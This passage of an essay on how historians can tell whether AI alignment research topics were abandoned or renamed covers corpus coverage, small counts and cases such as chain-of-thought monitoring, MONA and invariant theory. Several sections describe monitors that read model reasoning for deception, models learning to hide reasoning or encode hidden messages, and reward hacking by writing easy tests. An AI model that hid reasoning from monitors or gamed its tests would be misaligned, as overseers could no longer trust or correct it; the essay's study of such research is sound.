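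With enough known works, a historian can also correct the count. Suppose a search of the corpus returns 32 papers for 2022 and 14 for 2025, a fall of 56%. The historian knows of 20 works from each year, and the corpus contains 16 of those from 2022 but 8 of those from 2025, so its coverage has dropped from 80% to 40%. Dividing each year's count by its coverage, as for indexing lag, gives 40 papers for 2022 and 35 for 2025, so most of the apparent fall came from the drop in coverage.

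That corrected figure is still rough. When 8 works out of 20 are in the corpus, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 22% to 61%, so the corrected count for 2025 could be from 23 to 64. If the historian had found 40 works out of 100 in the corpus, the range would narrow to between 28 and 45. Few alignment topics have 100 known works in a single year, so the historian may need to combine several years.

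Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what fraction of a later catch is marked. The estimate is too low if the marked fish are easier to catch than the rest. Similarly, a well-known paper is more likely to appear in both the historian's list and the database, so the check overestimates coverage and the corrected count is too low.

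This bias is worst when the list and the corpus have a common source. Many of the papers in the 2025 survey came from arXiv searches, so using the survey to test arXiv's coverage would make that coverage look better than it is. A list based on researchers' own publication pages would be a fairer test, especially if it included people who rarely post on arXiv.

Division cannot correct the count for a year in which the corpus contains none of the known works. The historian then has to find where those works appeared and count the papers and posts there.

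## Research that continues under another name

Even in a complete database, a search for a topic's old name can miss most of the papers on it if researchers now call the topic something else. Sometimes the new name is chosen by people other than those doing the research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replaced the term "prosaic alignment", for work on aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods, with "iterative alignment", on the grounds that a name should be one that the people it covers would endorse. A researcher listed in the same edition under "Altair agent foundations" commented that the project was now "Dovetail research". That name had not yet appeared anywhere in public, and the researcher thought that printing it might help people who searched for the project later.

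### How a search loses recall

If a topic gains a new name and each paper uses only one of the two names, a historian who searches for the old name will miss every paper that uses the new one, even in a complete corpus. The publication count can therefore fall while research on the topic continues.

| Year | Papers on the topic | Share using the old name | Papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
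| 2 | 25 | 60% | 15 |
| 3 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 10% | 4 |

A search for a topic's old name finds only the papers that still use it, and their share of all papers on the topic is the search's recall. The count falls whenever recall shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Here the number of papers doubled but recall fell to a ninth of its earlier value, so the count fell by 78%.

A search for the new name alone would instead exaggerate the topic's growth, returning 2, 10, 24 and 36 papers, an eighteenfold rise. A historian who ran both searches and treated the names as separate topics would describe one line of research ending while another grew rapidly. Searching for both names at once gives the right totals, but only a historian who already knows the new name can do that.

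Small differences in wording can also affect publication counts. The agenda that the 2024 survey called "externalised reasoning oversight" began in a post that spelled the first word "externalized". Arb Research, which produced the 2025 edition, added "steerability" to its arXiv search because some academics use that word where others write "alignment".

### Obliteration by incorporation

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing, or even knowing, its source. This happened to his own phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which most people now use without thinking of him.

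The information scientist Katherine McCain studied the process using about a thousand articles that mention evolutionarily stable strategies, an idea closely associated with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Such strategies are behaviours that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. McCain looked for articles that used the phrase without citing Maynard Smith, and compared the evidence from reference lists with the evidence from full texts. The comparison matters because an author may cite a textbook for the idea instead. A search for only Maynard Smith in the reference list would count that article as a case of obliteration, although it does cite a source for the idea.

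In McCain's example, many articles used the name without the citation, so a word search would still find them but citation tracing would not. Citation tracing can find renamed work that a word search misses, as long as researchers still cite the topic's founders. A topic that loses both its name and its citations is the hardest to follow. If 40% of the papers on a topic no longer cite its founding work, tracing citations to that work will find at most 60% of the papers.

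### The case of externalised reasoning oversight

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had turned to AI safety research, posted a proposal called "Externalized reasoning oversight". Researchers had recently found that language models solved more logic and mathematics problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Lanham suggested using those steps to supervise the models.

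The plan had three parts. Researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, meaning that it led to the answer. They might also have to build models that reasoned authentically, for instance by giving a model fewer layers so that it could do less reasoning without writing it down. Automated tools would then scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking, and could block an action and raise an alarm. Lanham also considered training models on people's approval of their reasoning, but warned that this could lead models to hide their reasoning.

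By July 2023 Lanham was working with colleagues at Anthropic, and they published two papers on the first part of the plan. A summary post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, describes ways to measure how well a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer. One is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 in steps and gets 180. If a researcher inserts a mistake into the steps and the model still answers 180, the steps probably did not produce the answer. Whether the models used their written reasoning depended on the task and the size of the model.

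The vocabulary had already begun to change. "Faithful" reasoning had replaced Lanham's 2022 term, "authentic" reasoning, and neither paper had "externalized reasoning oversight" in its title.

The 2024 survey listed Anthropic's agenda among those without public outputs, but it also listed as active a similar plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In his plan, one model would do the reasoning and another would write the answer users see, so that the first had no incentive to make its reasoning look good. A third would paraphrase the reasoning to destroy any hidden code in it. The survey estimated that one full-time researcher was working on this plan. So the topic had at least one public output that year.

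In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* there is an entry called "Chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 full-time researchers. None of the 15 outputs that the entry names has "externalised reasoning" in its title, in either spelling. Even the new name is a poor search term for titles. Only five of the 15 contain "chain of thought monitoring" or "chain of thought monitorability", with or without hyphens. The others have titles such as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*

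Two of the 17 outputs, both by Bowen Baker and colleagues, are a paper and a shorter account of the same work, but the growth is far too large for double counting to explain.

#### Whether it is the same topic

The stated aims match closely. Lanham wanted "automated oversight tools that scan its reasoning process for elements we don't approve of". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an agenda paper by Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors, defines a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The 2025 survey describes the purpose as detecting misalignment, scheming or deception, which were also Lanham's main targets.

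Lanham wrote about language models that people prompted to reason in steps. Korbak and colleagues later wrote about reasoning models, which companies train to reason at length before answering. This training typically rewards the final answer without directly judging the reasoning, so a model's reasoning may reveal an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. This possibility gave researchers a new argument for a method Lanham had already proposed.

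The people overlap only partly. The 2025 entry does not name Lanham, but it lists Leo Gao and Owain Evans, both of whom Lanham had thanked in 2022 for conversations about the proposal. It also lists Anthropic as a funder, so the empty 2024 entry does not show that the company had given up on the subject.

Work on chain-of-thought monitoring partly acknowledges its origins. A history of the topic from Stanford AI Lab credits Lanham with developing the idea in 2022, and its writers thank Korbak for helpful conversations. Korbak and colleagues also use the phrase "externalized reasoning property" for the condition that makes monitoring possible, which is that a model has to reason in text on hard enough tasks and people can by default understand that text.

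Readers may find it harder to trace later documents back to 2022. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body set up by AI companies, recommends making monitorability a key metric in decisions about developing and deploying models. Its first two footnotes cite four papers, all from 2024 or 2025. If most writers start from the recent papers, the 2022 post could eventually undergo the obliteration that Merton described.

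Researchers have taken up the testing and monitoring in Lanham's original plan much more than the design of new models. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* notes that there is much work on unfaithful reasoning and comparatively little on stopping developers from moving to "neuralese", reasoning that takes place in a model's internal activations instead of in words. The post proposes designing models that keep more of their reasoning in text, which is very close to the second part of Lanham's plan.

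#### A pause or a change of name

Stanford AI Lab gives a different account of the quiet period. It dates the first practical demonstration to November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues tested a monitor that read the "thoughts" and actions of AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Their paper's title, *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, contains neither name for the topic. The phrase "CoT monitoring" first appeared on arXiv in March 2025, in the paper by Baker and colleagues. The history describes the problem as dormant between the two papers.

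One possible reason is that chain-of-thought reasoning did not yet seem to matter much for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Six days later, a large analysis of earlier models found that writing out reasoning steps mostly did not help outside mathematics, logic and coding. Once companies were training models to reason at length, researchers had more reasoning to monitor and a stronger motive to monitor it. Stanford AI Lab offers this explanation cautiously because published papers cannot show what researchers were discussing.

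Dormancy and absorption could both have happened here. Experiments on monitoring may well have paused for more than a year while related work on faithful reasoning continued, and then resumed under a new name. In either case, researchers had not abandoned the topic. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and examined how this changes with more training and longer reasoning.

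The speed of the revival suggested that the topic was older than its name. The agenda paper with 41 authors appeared only four months after the phrase reached arXiv, and Stanford AI Lab points out that papers with so many authors usually follow years of slow progress. When a supposedly new topic starts with a large, organised community, a historian should look for what its members called it before.

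### Four tests of continuity

Arb Research's compilers faced a similar problem when deciding which papers belonged to one agenda. Their criteria were "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators." A historian who wants to know whether later work continues an earlier topic can ask four things:

- **Question:** would an answer to the later question also answer the earlier one, at least in part?
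- **Method:** do the researchers use the same technique, or a recognisable development of it?
- **People:** did those who worked on the earlier topic, or their students and close colleagues, take part in the later work?
- **Acknowledged descent:** do the later researchers say that they are building on the earlier work?

The question and the method matter most, because together they define a topic. Two groups that use the same method on the same question are working on the same topic, even if the second has never heard of the first. In that case, the historian can conclude that the topic is still active, but not that the first group influenced the second.

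Following researchers to their later papers can help locate work that continues a topic, but it is weak proof of continuity because researchers change subjects. An acknowledgement of earlier work is stronger evidence of influence, although it can also mislead. An author may cite a famous predecessor out of politeness, or leave out an obscure one whose idea they heard in conversation.

### Approval-based training and recursive reward modelling

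In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose each action according to how highly an overseer would rate it. Researchers later studied myopia, which means caring only about the near future. An AI system that does not plan far ahead has less reason to deceive people now to gain something later.

Both ideas reappear in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*. If an AI system writes tests for a program and then the program itself, training that rewards early steps for their later consequences can teach it to write easy tests that its own code will pass. MONA rewards each step without regard to what the system later achieves with it, so the system has no incentive to set up a scheme over several steps. The reward still takes the future into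 account because it includes a human overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be.

MONA closely matches earlier research on myopia and approval in its method, and its title contains both "myopic" and "approval". It addresses only part of the same question, because it changes what training rewards, while some earlier researchers asked how to verify that a trained model was myopic internally. Christiano did not coauthor it, so a historian who followed only his publications would have missed it.

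The 2025 survey lists the work twice, once under Google DeepMind with a title containing "Managed Myopia", and once as the paper, under "Black-box make-AI-solve-it". A search of titles for "myopia" would find only the first entry.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, is harder to judge. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate an AI system's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains on those predictions. In the recursive version, AI assistants help people rate work that is too difficult for them to rate alone. Developers train those assistants in the same way, if necessary with help from simpler assistants.

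The 2024 survey describes recursive reward modelling as "supposedly not dead", and two of its other entries point to where the work may have continued. The entry on OpenAI's Superalignment team lists the method as part of the team's plan and Leike as one of the people involved. Under a different heading, the survey lists *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper in which AI critics help people find mistakes in computer code.

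The critics do what the assistants in the 2018 proposal were meant to do, and Leike worked on both. But one layer of assistance is not recursive. Showing that the original method continued in full would require evidence that AI assistants had helped people train other assistants. By the 2025 edition, Leike led a team at Anthropic called Scalable Alignment, and OpenAI had "no named successor to Superalignment". Researchers were clearly still working on the wider question of how to supervise work that people cannot easily check, but the evidence supports only the claim that later work absorbed part of the recursive method.

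### When absorption is a polite word for abandonment

A sceptic could fairly object that some later paper will always resemble an earlier topic, so a historian who accepts loose resemblances will never find that a topic was abandoned. Sometimes the later work no longer addresses the original question.

Work on a technique can continue after researchers stop pursuing the question that led to it. Shard theory holds that a mind's behaviour comes from many separate influences, or shards, each active in certain situations. Its proponents hoped to learn which kinds of training would strengthen the human-friendly shards. By 2024 the survey described the theory's descendants as "more of an empirical ML agenda" and listed gradient routing among their outputs. This technique confines what a neural network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. In 2025 the survey listed the gradient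 routing paper under unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour from a model.

Someone who uses gradient routing to remove a model's knowledge of virology is continuing the method, but they are not working on shard theory's central question unless they also want to know how values form. If all remaining work used the method without studying that question, a historian could correctly write that researchers had abandoned it, however often they cited shard theory's proponents.

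A research group can also keep its name after its aim changes. The Causal Incentives group now uses diagrams of cause and effect to understand AI agents. According to the 2024 survey, its original purpose was to design environments in which agents would have no incentive to defect, "hence the name". A count of the group's papers would show no break where the aim changed.

The original purpose may have survived, though. The 2025 survey lists the paper *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* under the heading "Control". Its first author, Ryan Carey, was among those named in the Causal Incentives entry a year earlier. At least one member of the group was therefore still publishing on incentives, in a part of the survey where someone following the group's name might not look.

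The sceptic's objection therefore makes the tests more necessary. A historian who claims that a topic was absorbed into later work should be able to name that work and say which part of the topic it continues. If nobody can name any, the claim adds no evidence beyond the publication count.

### Whether human feedback continues value learning

The tests can give different results, as they do for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before companies used this method to train chatbots, AI safety researchers had studied value learning, the problem of how an AI system could work out what people want when people make mistakes and do not always act on their values. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Another was the assistance game, a mathematical model in which an AI system helps a person without knowing the person's goal in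 advance.

The size of value learning as a topic depends greatly on whether human feedback counts as a continuation of it. The 2024 survey estimated that over 1,000 full-time researchers worked on iterative alignment, which includes human feedback and related methods, and ten or more on assistance games and reward learning. A historian would describe value learning as one of the largest topics in the field if the first group is included, and as a small specialty otherwise.

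There is a good case for continuity of method, since both approaches infer a reward from evidence about what people want. Training on human feedback usually relies on people's comparisons of a model's answers, while value learning also considers what people do. The 2024 survey seems to support the connection, since it calls human feedback and recursive reward modelling the "industrialised forms" of reward learning. However, this is an outside judgement, not an acknowledgement by the people who train chatbots.

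There is some overlap in researchers. The 2024 survey lists Anca Dragan under assistance games, and the 2025 survey lists her under training done after a model's initial training, the category that includes human feedback. But Dragan also leads safety work at Google DeepMind, so this may reflect the breadth of her job more than research that led directly from one topic to the other.

Value learning researchers and engineers who train models on human ratings differ most in the questions they ask. When the compilers tried to reconstruct why someone might expect iterative alignment to work, they included the assumptions that a model will learn roughly human concepts and that noise in the data will not rule out people's real preferences. Value learning researchers investigate such assumptions, but an engineer who uses ratings to make a chatbot more polite may have no interest in whether those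 ratings match what people value on reflection.

Work on human feedback therefore still uses the method of value learning but addresses only part of its question. Historians should sort this work by the question it addresses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for example, is about what can go wrong when a system optimises a learned reward. It bears directly on chatbot training, but it also clearly belongs to the older project of value learning, and the 2024 survey lists it there.

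The field did not abandon value learning when human feedback became popular. The 2025 survey still has an entry for assistance games, with five outputs. The entry covers how AI assistants can learn people's preferences when the assistants are uncertain and can observe only part of what is going on.

### Searching without relying on the name

Citation tracing starts from a topic's founding works and finds the papers that cite them, then the papers that cite those. For externalised reasoning, a historian could start from the 2022 post and the two 2023 papers. The papers are a better starting point because citation databases often omit forum posts.

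This method still misses work that cites only recent sources, and returns a lot of irrelevant work. A paper might cite the 2023 results in one sentence and then spend ten pages on improving a model's math score. The number of irrelevant papers grows with each step. If 100 papers cite the starting work and 50 others cite each of those, the second step can add as many as 5,000 papers, most of them probably on other topics.

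Comparing the text of papers avoids relying on citations. A program can rank papers by how closely their abstracts resemble known examples, much as Kirchner and colleagues' classifier did. It could connect "externalized reasoning" with "chain-of-thought monitoring" because the sentences around those terms describe similar things.

But papers that use similar wording may address different questions. Papers on improving models' reasoning and papers on catching models misbehaving both discuss chains of thought at length. The program may also miss a group that keeps its question but changes its method, since most of an abstract usually describes the method. Arb Research tried automated clustering for the 2025 edition of its survey and found that it "wasn't very good". Its compilers drew up the categories themselves and warn that these are specific to that year, so even the survey's headings are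 not stable search terms.

Citation tracing and text similarity find more papers together than either does alone. Suppose there are 40 papers on a topic. Citation tracing finds 24 and text similarity finds 28, including 18 that both find. Together they find 34, or 85%. A historian who does not know the true total can estimate it from the overlap, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and recapturing fish. Here the estimate is 24 × 28 / 18, or about 37. It is too low because the two methods tend to miss the same papers. A newcomer who uses unfamiliar terms is also less likely to cite the older work.

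The historian can then read the papers, note the terms they use for the topic, and add those to the original search. The expanded search needs to cover every year, since adding new terms only to the recent years would create a false rise. Someone still has to read the results. Stanford AI Lab counted about 30 papers that used the term "CoT monitoring" in roughly its first year, few enough for one person to read in a week or two. Naihin and colleagues' experiment would not be among them, because they published it 16 months before the term appeared on arXiv.

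## Small research communities and small numbers

One person can read every paper on a topic that has only 30 of them, but counts that small also vary a lot by chance. If a topic drops from 80 papers a year to 40, something has almost certainly changed. A drop from 8 to 4 is the same percentage but could easily be chance.

### How large a fall chance can produce

If the underlying rate of publication stayed the same during the drop from 8 papers to 4, each of the 12 papers was as likely to come out in the earlier year as in the later one, so the split between the years would resemble 12 tosses of a fair coin. Twelve tosses divide 8 to 4, or more unevenly, in either direction about 39% of the time. This figure, called a two-sided p-value, is the probability of a change at least this large if the rate stayed the same, not the probability that the rate stayed the same.

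| Earlier count | Later count | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 28 | 14 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 40 | below 0.001 |

By convention, researchers take a p-value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A halving in the number of papers meets that threshold only if the earlier count is about 28 or more. A topic that starts with 8 papers would have to fall to 1 to meet it.

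Small counts can also hide a real decline. If the underlying rate fell from eight papers a year to four, the test would reach the 0.05 threshold only about 13% of the time, so a p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that nothing changed. Adding years together helps, since five-year totals of 40 and 20 give a p-value of about 0.01, but the totals don't show which year the decline began.

The coin-toss test assumes that papers appear independently, but they often don't. Suppose each project produced ten papers, so the 80 papers came from 8 projects and the 40 came from 4. The number of projects then fell from 8 to 4, so the evidence is about as weak as in the first row of the table.

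The choice of starting year matters too. If a topic's expected output stays at six papers a year for nine years, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of those years will have ten or more. The next year will still have six on average. A historian who starts from the topic's best year will therefore often find a fall of 40% that is due to chance alone.

### When a few people write most of the papers

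In a small community, one person's decision can change the count for a whole topic. Kirchner and colleagues sorted alignment research into five groups, and the table below shows how much the two most prolific authors wrote in each. Articles they wrote together count twice, so the percentages are upper limits.

| Group | Articles | By the top two authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of alignment | 988 | 249 | 25% |
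| AI systems that act in an environment | 567 | 89 | 16% |
| Human values | 670 | 86 | 13% |
| AI governance | 383 | 40 | 10% |
| Systems that turn an input into an output | 593 | 37 | 6% |

In the foundations group, Stuart Armstrong had 154 articles and Scott Garrabrant had 95. If both had stopped writing and everyone else had continued as before, the count would have dropped by up to a quarter. The five most prolific authors account for up to 45% of the group's articles. These totals cover all years up to early 2022, so the effect in any one year could have been larger or smaller.

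Armstrong was also among the five most prolific authors in three of the other groups. Someone who tracked each group separately would have seen four counts fall in the year Armstrong stopped, and might have taken them as four independent signs that theoretical work was declining.

One prolific author can make a fall in publications overstate or understate the loss of researchers. A topic might have 13 researchers, one of whom writes 24 papers a year while the other twelve write 2 each, for a total of 48. The count would halve if the prolific author left, leaving twelve researchers, or if the other twelve left, leaving one.

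A historian can tell these cases apart by counting the people who published on the topic each year, but must know which names belong to the same person. The fifth most prolific author in the foundations group, with 44 articles, wrote under the pseudonym "Diffractor". If this author began to publish under a real name, a count of authors would show one author leaving and another arriving.

Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, the additional papers in the field were more likely to come from researchers who had not been active in it before, and an unusually large number of those papers became highly cited. The results suggest that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leader who is still alive, and that some barriers to newcomers remain after the leader's death. A topic's publication count could therefore fall when its main author leaves and recover later as other people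 publish on it.

### A topic that "almost disappeared"

A topic can also seem to vanish because the field around it has grown. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. They write that agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's first research agenda, "almost disappeared" between 2020 and 2025, as its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

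Silva and Oduro give that result as percentages, but they also report the number of safety papers, so the number on agent foundations is easy to work out.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the corpus | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Share on agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Papers on agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

The number of agent foundations papers in the corpus rose slightly, from 6 in the first year to 8 in the last. The six-year total is 37, which leaves 23 for the four years in between, or about 6 a year. Output at these conferences may have varied from year to year, but the totals show no decline. The rise from 6 to 8 is not evidence of growth either, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 79% of the time.

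Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell because the total number of safety papers grew to about 38 times what it had been, while the number on agent foundations increased by a third. Interpretability is an even clearer example of a topic that lost share without being abandoned. Interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, but the number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417.

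Silva and Oduro mark shares as unstable for years with fewer than 50 safety papers, including 2020, which had only 34. One more paper on agent foundations would have raised the topic's 2020 share by about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 8% to 34%. Even 8% is far above 0.6%, so the fall in share is real, although its size is uncertain.

In 2020, about one in six safety papers at these conferences was on agent foundations. By 2025, the share was well under one in a hundred. The topic attracted few of the many people who began to publish on safety in those years. It became marginal at these conferences, but the steady number of papers is evidence that researchers did not abandon it.

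With counts this small, a difference of two papers would matter a great deal, and the labels are not exact because the language models saw only titles and abstracts. When Silva and Oduro had a second model relabel a sample, the two models agreed on a paper's subject group 85% of the time. If the first model had missed three papers from 2020 and wrongly included three from 2025, the true counts would be 9 and 5 instead of 6 and 8. The corpus also contains only main-track conference papers, so it leaves out the forum where much of this theory appears.

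Agent foundations' share of safety papers also depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, centred on highly capable AI systems. They compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from overlapping conferences under a broader definition. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27% were in Silva and Oduro's safety class. A broader definition would add many papers on other subjects to the total and could make agent foundations' share smaller still, even if no theorist changed subject.

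### Losing half of a topic's prominence in a month

Shares can also fall very quickly. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Paper Espresso* that the median AI topic takes eight months to peak and then loses half its prominence within one month. If prominence measured research effort, this would mean that researchers routinely drop topics within weeks.

The figure describes each topic's prominence, which is its share of the labels on popular preprints. This share depends on what readers find exciting as well as on what researchers do. Du and colleagues took 13,388 preprints from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where people vote for notable new work and which carries about 2–3% of what appears on arXiv. They had a language model label each preprint with its topics. For every topic with at least 15 papers and four active months, they divided the topic's labels in each month by all the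 labels assigned that month.

Chance could explain much of the sudden drop, because the calculation starts from each topic's best month. Suppose a topic averages a steady two papers a month in the feed for a year. There is about an 84% chance that its best month will have four or more papers, and about a two-thirds chance that the following month will have two or fewer. The topic would then appear to have lost half its prominence in a month, even though its average had not changed. Chance matters less for large topics, but a topic needed only 15 papers to qualify.

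The feed grew from 259 papers in May 2023 to 923 in October 2025. A topic with five papers in each of those months would have fallen from about 1.9% of the feed to about 0.5%. Du and colleagues place large language models and diffusion models in the "Trough of Disillusionment", a phase in Gartner's model of technological hype, because the two topics' shares were declining "even as absolute counts grow". A reader who saw only the phase's name would probably think researchers had lost interest.

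Papers written with the help of AI can make a topic's share of papers fall further, even if nobody leaves the topic. Suppose theorists write 20 of the 1,000 papers that appear in a month, or 2%. If AI tools let everyone else write twice as many papers, the theorists' 20 become about 1% of the total.

The theorists' count can also be misleading if they use the same tools. If half of them leave and the rest double their output, the count stays at 20 even though effort has halved. A steady count has been fairly good evidence of steady effort, but it becomes weaker as AI does more of the work of writing papers.

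### The death and return of invariant theory

Six or eight papers a year may come from only a handful of people. A topic they still work on is by definition not abandoned, but it is fair to ask how much the persistence of so few people means. The best-known case is invariant theory, a branch of algebra that mathematicians declared dead more than a century ago.

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the variables in a polynomial change in certain ways. For the polynomial ax² + bxy + cy², one invariant is b² − 4ac. For x² + 4xy + 3y², this equals 16 − 12 = 4. Replacing x with x + y gives x² + 6xy + 8y², for which it equals 36 − 32 = 4. Kogan (2023), in *Invariants*, traces the classical theory to an 1845 paper by Arthur Cayley and calls the task mathematicians faced overwhelming even for polynomials in two variables.

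In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite list of invariants always generates all the others. Buchsbaum recalls in *Hilbert Revisited* that graduate students used to be told that this paper killed off invariant theory. But its theorems became fundamental to commutative algebra, a large modern subject. Kogan describes Hilbert's work as ending the classical period and stimulating several new fields, where invariant theory now has its place.

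The sociologist Charles Fisher's 1966 article *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* examined the decline of invariant theory and included statistics. A hostile reviewer complained that Fisher never explained whether he meant invariant theory in general or only its algebraic branch. It was therefore unclear whether the statistics included differential invariants, which Kogan traces to Sophus Lie's work in the 1880s. If one branch shrinks while another grows, the total can rise or fall depending on which branches are counted.

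The reviewer also objected that Fisher had not compared invariant theory with other mathematical theories. Variational calculus, for example, had become part of functional analysis, and analytical number theory seemed for the moment to have exhausted its methods. Without such comparisons, a reader cannot tell whether the decline of invariant theory was unusual, and any argument based on a single topic's falling publication count has the same weakness.

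In the reviewer's opinion, other disciplines had absorbed essential parts of the theory, but mathematicians had forgotten the symbolic method and no other discipline had taken it up. This method was the special notation and rules that nineteenth-century mathematicians used to calculate invariants. If the reviewer was right, mathematicians had abandoned a method while other disciplines continued to study some of the questions, and a single count for "invariant theory" would have mixed the two.

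Fisher returned to the subject in *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), which follows the careers of the mathematicians involved and treats their ideas as inseparable from their social setting. Fisher observed that scientists usually expect good work to attract attention on its merits, and notice that they need "a generation of successors" only when their speciality is rising, declining or under attack. Universities did not supply those successors automatically, because in mathematics, more than in physics, the next holder of a professorship is likely to work on quite different problems.

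A topic without students can take decades to disappear. Suppose 12 researchers have 36-year careers with evenly spaced retirements, and none trains a successor. One retires every three years, so half are still working after 18 years. Over any five-year period the topic loses only one or two people, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation in the publication count. The decline would become visible in the count only long after the failure to recruit that caused it.

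Herbert Turnbull was one of the British mathematicians whose biographies Fisher used, and he wrote the obituaries of two of the others, Edwin Elliott and Alfred Young. Turnbull died in 1961, seventy-one years after the paper that had supposedly ended the subject.

Kung and Rota (1984) compared invariant theory to a phoenix and wrote that it was once again at the forefront of mathematics. Modern algebra had developed during the theory's long eclipse, and in their view mathematicians were now using it for its intended purpose. Dowker (2001), in *The Theory of Invariants and Interaction Symmetries*, credits a later revival of the theory's computational side to computer algebra, image recognition and computer-aided design. Dowker reissued a 1965 report unchanged, partly because of this renewed activity. The report would appear as new work from 2001 in a count by posting date.

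It is harder to tell whether the same theory had returned. Goldstein (2019), in *Long-term history and ephemeral configurations*, describes how historians of mathematics have become wary of treating old and new results as the same merely because modern mathematicians can recognise them as equivalent. In Goldstein's view, historians also have to explain how people came to see the two as the same. A claim that a topic revived needs the same support as a claim that later work absorbed it.

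### Neural networks and gravitational waves

Neural networks went through a similar decline and recovery within a few decades. Around 1960, much of the interest was in the perceptron, a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks have strict limits. For example, a single perceptron cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people in AI used these proofs.

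According to the official history, the proofs showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran argues that this interpretation became official because symbolic AI, a rival approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, was becoming established and gaining control over funding and authority. Researchers in the area could interpret the proofs in more than one way, and the official history changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Olazaran's thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, describes the controversy as closing against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopening twenty years later.

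A proof that one goal is unattainable need not end work on the wider subject. Fisher points out that Hilbert and others continued to work on mathematical logic after Kurt Gödel showed Hilbert's main aim to be unattainable, because the field had many other questions to study. Similarly, a few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s. An observer in 1975 who accepted the official history would have called the topic abandoned, and the small number of papers would have seemed to confirm it. The Scientist's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field* later described two organisations fighting over the conferences and journals of a subject that had once had no society of its own.

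Around 1969, the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had used large aluminium cylinders to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups could not reproduce the results, and by the late 1970s most physicists rejected them. Weber defended them until his death in 2000. That year, the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of how such claims survive after most scientists have rejected them.

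Other physicists kept searching for gravitational waves with different instruments and detected them in 2015. Most of these physicists did not believe Weber's results. Papers defending his results showed that Weber and a few allies were still at work, but they were poor evidence of how the search was going.

### What a few holdouts can preserve

Small groups matter partly because people who keep working on an unfashionable topic can teach anyone who becomes interested. They know which approaches failed and which problems are still open, and much of this never appears in papers. Goldstein notes that after Carl Friedrich Gauss published a book on number theory in 1801, parts of it grew into disciplines, while only isolated mathematicians took up its tests for prime numbers. Such tests later became essential to cryptography, which a count of nineteenth-century publications would have given little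 reason to expect.

A group can also keep working on a topic after it declines without doing much to sustain it. Its members may publish out of habit, mostly for each other, and the work may stop when they retire. Even if the topic later revives, they may have had little to do with it. Kung and Rota credit the revival of invariant theory to tools from modern algebra and combinatorics, and Dowker credits computers and new applications. The subject might have revived just as strongly if Turnbull had taken up something else in 1920.

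Survivorship bias also makes revivals seem more common than they are. If 100 topics each dwindled to a few researchers and 5 later revived, most of the stories told would be about those 5, and readers might conclude that researchers who stay with a shrinking topic are usually proved right. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportion. Doing so would require a list of small topics made before anyone knew which ones would revive.

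A topic's prospects depend heavily on recruitment, so the survival of a small group is weak evidence about them. The eight conference papers on agent foundations from 2025 may come from the same people who wrote the six from 2020, or from researchers who were still students then. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labelled data, and readers could then check in a few minutes by comparing the names on the fourteen papers.

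## What evidence would establish abandonment

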